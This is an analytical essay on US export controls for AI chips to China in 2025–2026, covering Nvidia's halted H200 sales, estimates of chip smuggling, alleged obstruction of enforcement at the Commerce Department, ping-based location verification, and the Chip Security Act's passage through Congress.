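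By early November 2026, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. That is nearly 300 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, and almost twice what the Diffusion Rule would have let one validated company build up in India by the end of 2027. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

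### What Nvidia argues now

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about 6% of the quarterly data-centre revenue that Kraus had quoted a year and a half earlier. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that the shipments had stopped and that the company planned no more. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

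Huang had resigned the week before, amid allegations about his relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. CNAS has since referred to his "dramatic return" to Nvidia. Until his resignation, he was the chief advocate of selling to China. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

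The best argument for that view is that Chinese companies that keep using American chips will have less reason to develop their own. Tang and Tran (2026) found little sign of this in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. They concluded that H200 sales would help Chinese laboratories train frontier models in the short term but would not alter China's push to replace American technology. Beijing's import restrictions support the latter point. If the government is willing to restrict chips that its own companies want, it is unlikely to give up on a domestic industry because Washington has relaxed its rules.

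The same restrictions complicate the argument of some of Nvidia's critics. CNAS wrote in August 2025 that the H20 reversal had given Beijing "exactly what it wanted", yet a year later Beijing was rejecting a much better chip. Chinese AI companies and the Chinese government evidently want different things. For an organisation with CAIP's concerns, the import restrictions would be poor protection anyway, because Beijing could lift them whenever it judged the need for computing power more pressing.

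Nvidia's public tone has changed since Finkle's statement. On the day Kress announced the halt, the company introduced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first board chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

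## Chip smuggling and chip security, 2025 to 2026

Two weeks after Nvidia announced its new board committee, Jensen Huang was back as chief executive and answering questions from the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the export rules.

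CAIP's answers to smuggling had been more field agents and the Chip Security Act, which Congress had still not passed when Huang testified.

### Counting smuggled chips

In June 2025, just as CAIP was closing, Grunewald and Fist published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was about 140,000, enough for nearly seventy clusters the size of the one that trained V3.

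Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Grunewald and Fist relied on indirect evidence. China had a long record of obtaining controlled American technology, and its AI companies had good reason to want Nvidia's chips. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, two had been trained on Chinese chips. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s.

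They call the marketplace data "patchy and likely unreliable", and it probably is, because sellers have reason to exaggerate and several brokers can advertise the same shipment. One start-up founder separately guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s, but he may have been repeating the same brokers' claims.

Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate total smuggling from scattered cases. A computer picks a plausible value for each unknown quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times with different values. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. According to CNAS's online summary, the model covers both small resales and large purchases by front companies, and its inputs include the number of front companies and the size of their orders.

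Multiplying several uncertain numbers makes the range very wide. An example with invented figures shows how:

10 companies × 10,000 chips × 50% sent to China = 50,000 chips

5 companies × 5,000 chips × 25% = 6,250 chips

20 companies × 20,000 chips × 100% = 400,000 chips

Each input in the second and third lines differs from the first by only a factor of two, but the highest total is 64 times the lowest. Elsewhere in the paper, Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000. In October 2023 they gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their central estimate had since risen about elevenfold.

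Grunewald and Fist also estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. The rest came from H20s, which were then legal, and from Huawei's chips. At the median estimate, perfect enforcement would have removed only a tenth of the new supply. They expected smuggling to matter more after the April 2025 H20 ban, but the administration lifted the ban within months.

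### Agents and the officials above them

BIS was poorly equipped to stop the smuggling. Grunewald and Fist found that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly only two Mandarin speakers on its staff as of May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly limited what it could investigate inside China. Its budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it to $313 million. BIS had roughly $55 million a year for enforcement, while smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases.

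CAIP's request for field agents addressed a real shortage. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly called for closer monitoring in countries where chips were likely to be diverted, especially those without a BIS officer. It also called for exploring location verification. CAIP's request was one of thousands of submissions for the plan, and there is no sign that it changed the text.

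Staffing may not have been the main problem. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source who says that cases "died inside Commerce". Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), which quotes the CBS report, adds that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025 and that frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI. VoteWiser's *Tom Cotton says Howard Lutnick must answer questions on Nvidia probe* attributes the allegations to four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the claim that he interfered "completely false". Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate on 17 December.

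If the insiders are right, officials were not pursuing the cases they already had, and more agents would mostly have brought them more cases. CAIP made its request on the assumption that the department's leaders wanted the rules enforced.

Rewarding whistleblowers would give BIS more informants without more staff. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would set up a reward program at BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Grunewald and Fist had recommended copying the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. The SEC had paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. But someone at BIS would still have to act on the tips.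 Grunewald and Fist also proposed letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf, which would depend less on the department.

### The cases of 2026

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This appears to be the case described in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), which reports that a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, was indicted that month.

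The H100 order in Grunewald and Fist's paper cost $50,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, more than a third of their median estimate for all of 2024. The chips may have cost more, the dates may differ, and the charges are unproven. But if prosecutors prove a single scheme of close to that size, the low end of the range, 10,000 chips, will look too low.

The Megaspeed case has drawn more attention, though much less is publicly known about it. Megaspeed is the Singapore data-centre company whose former head figured in Huang's resignation. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the US government's chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and federal agents inspected the company in person. The Justice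 Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December 2026. It cites a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said investigators had so far found no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia, according to VoteWiser. Since February 2025, Singapore has been conducting its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

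In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to develop its next model. If the report is true, it would be far better evidence for CAIP's enforcement request than anything known about V3, because Blackwell data-centre chips were never legal to sell to China.

### How a chip could prove where it is

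Location verification would let a chip's owner show that the chip had not gone to China. In the version Congress has discussed most, a trusted server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature shows that this chip replied and that it could not have prepared its reply in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

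Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance. For a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds:

10 ms × 200 km per ms = 2,000 km there and back

2,000 km ÷ 2 = at most 1,000 km from the server by fibre

Suppose the chip is meant to be in Singapore and the landmark is there too. The Chinese island province of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, so a signal would take at least 19 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, which is even farther away. The same reply to a server in Taipei would not rule out the mainland, because the Chinese coast is under 200 km away. The reply would have to arrive in less than two milliseconds to do that.

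Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A slow reply could therefore come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore on a congested network. A chip that never replies might be in China, broken or in a warehouse. This makes the method better at clearing honest owners than at catching smugglers, but it would still help an agency with six officers for half of Asia, because they could concentrate on the chips that had failed the check.

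The check works only if the key stays secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer from another machine. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip outside China would pass even if Chinese developers were using it remotely. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records a complaint by Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, that Chinese developers were using advanced chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

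### What the industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, recalls Nvidia's response in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that the company will make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, which would weaken the argument that tracking is infeasible.

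Nvidia has publicly objected on grounds of security and trust. In August 2025 David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would help hackers and damage confidence in American technology. Location verification doesn't require a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely. The server needs only the chip's identity and response time, not the owner's data or models. Some concern about security is still reasonable, because any new software can have flaws and a database of where the world's AI chips are would be an attractive target.

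The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. Most of this is consistent with the design, because a response time reveals only a rough location. But the design can't reassure a foreign buyer who suspects that the US government will ask for more later.

The costs depend on the version. Special hardware would have to go into new chips, while software could run on existing ones, though someone would still have to run the servers and investigate chips that failed. Some industry groups feared losing sales abroad, but in June 2026 a group of companies rejected that argument in a letter supporting the act. The act's proponents say it would make it safer to sell chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

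Five months later, the US restricted sales to both countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, which addresses the remote use that location checks would miss. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS apparently did not write it itself.

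The Action Fund had warned that without location verification, BIS would have to either restrict sales broadly and push buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more sales and accept more smuggling. In the November rule, BIS took the first course for five countries. A law-abiding data centre operator in Malaysia now needs a licence partly because it has no accepted way to prove that its chips are still there.

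### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025. There is no sign that CAIP's endorsement shaped the bill's text or won it votes.

The original bill would have required location verification before export, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025*. By July 2025 the requirement was looser. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists ping-based checks as one option alongside periodic audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and other methods the commerce secretary might accept.

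The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the log in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records a 42–0 vote.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out weaknesses in the committee's text. Rehman says she has no legal training, but her objections are based on its wording. Inspections need only be "periodic", so owners might know when to expect them and could move chips back in time. The Commerce Department decides which method to require, so it could choose paper certifications or audits and never require a ping. This gives the department a lot of discretion, given what its own investigators allege about 2025.

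In July 2026 the act came closer to being included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators would add it to their version of the bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. China objected within days. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) called the move a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

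Scott gave his approval on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already accepted all three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill, so the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law.

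The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the security requirement, so the deadline would be December 2027 if the bill becomes law this month. The requirement would apply to chips when they are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it would not help locate chips already smuggled into China.
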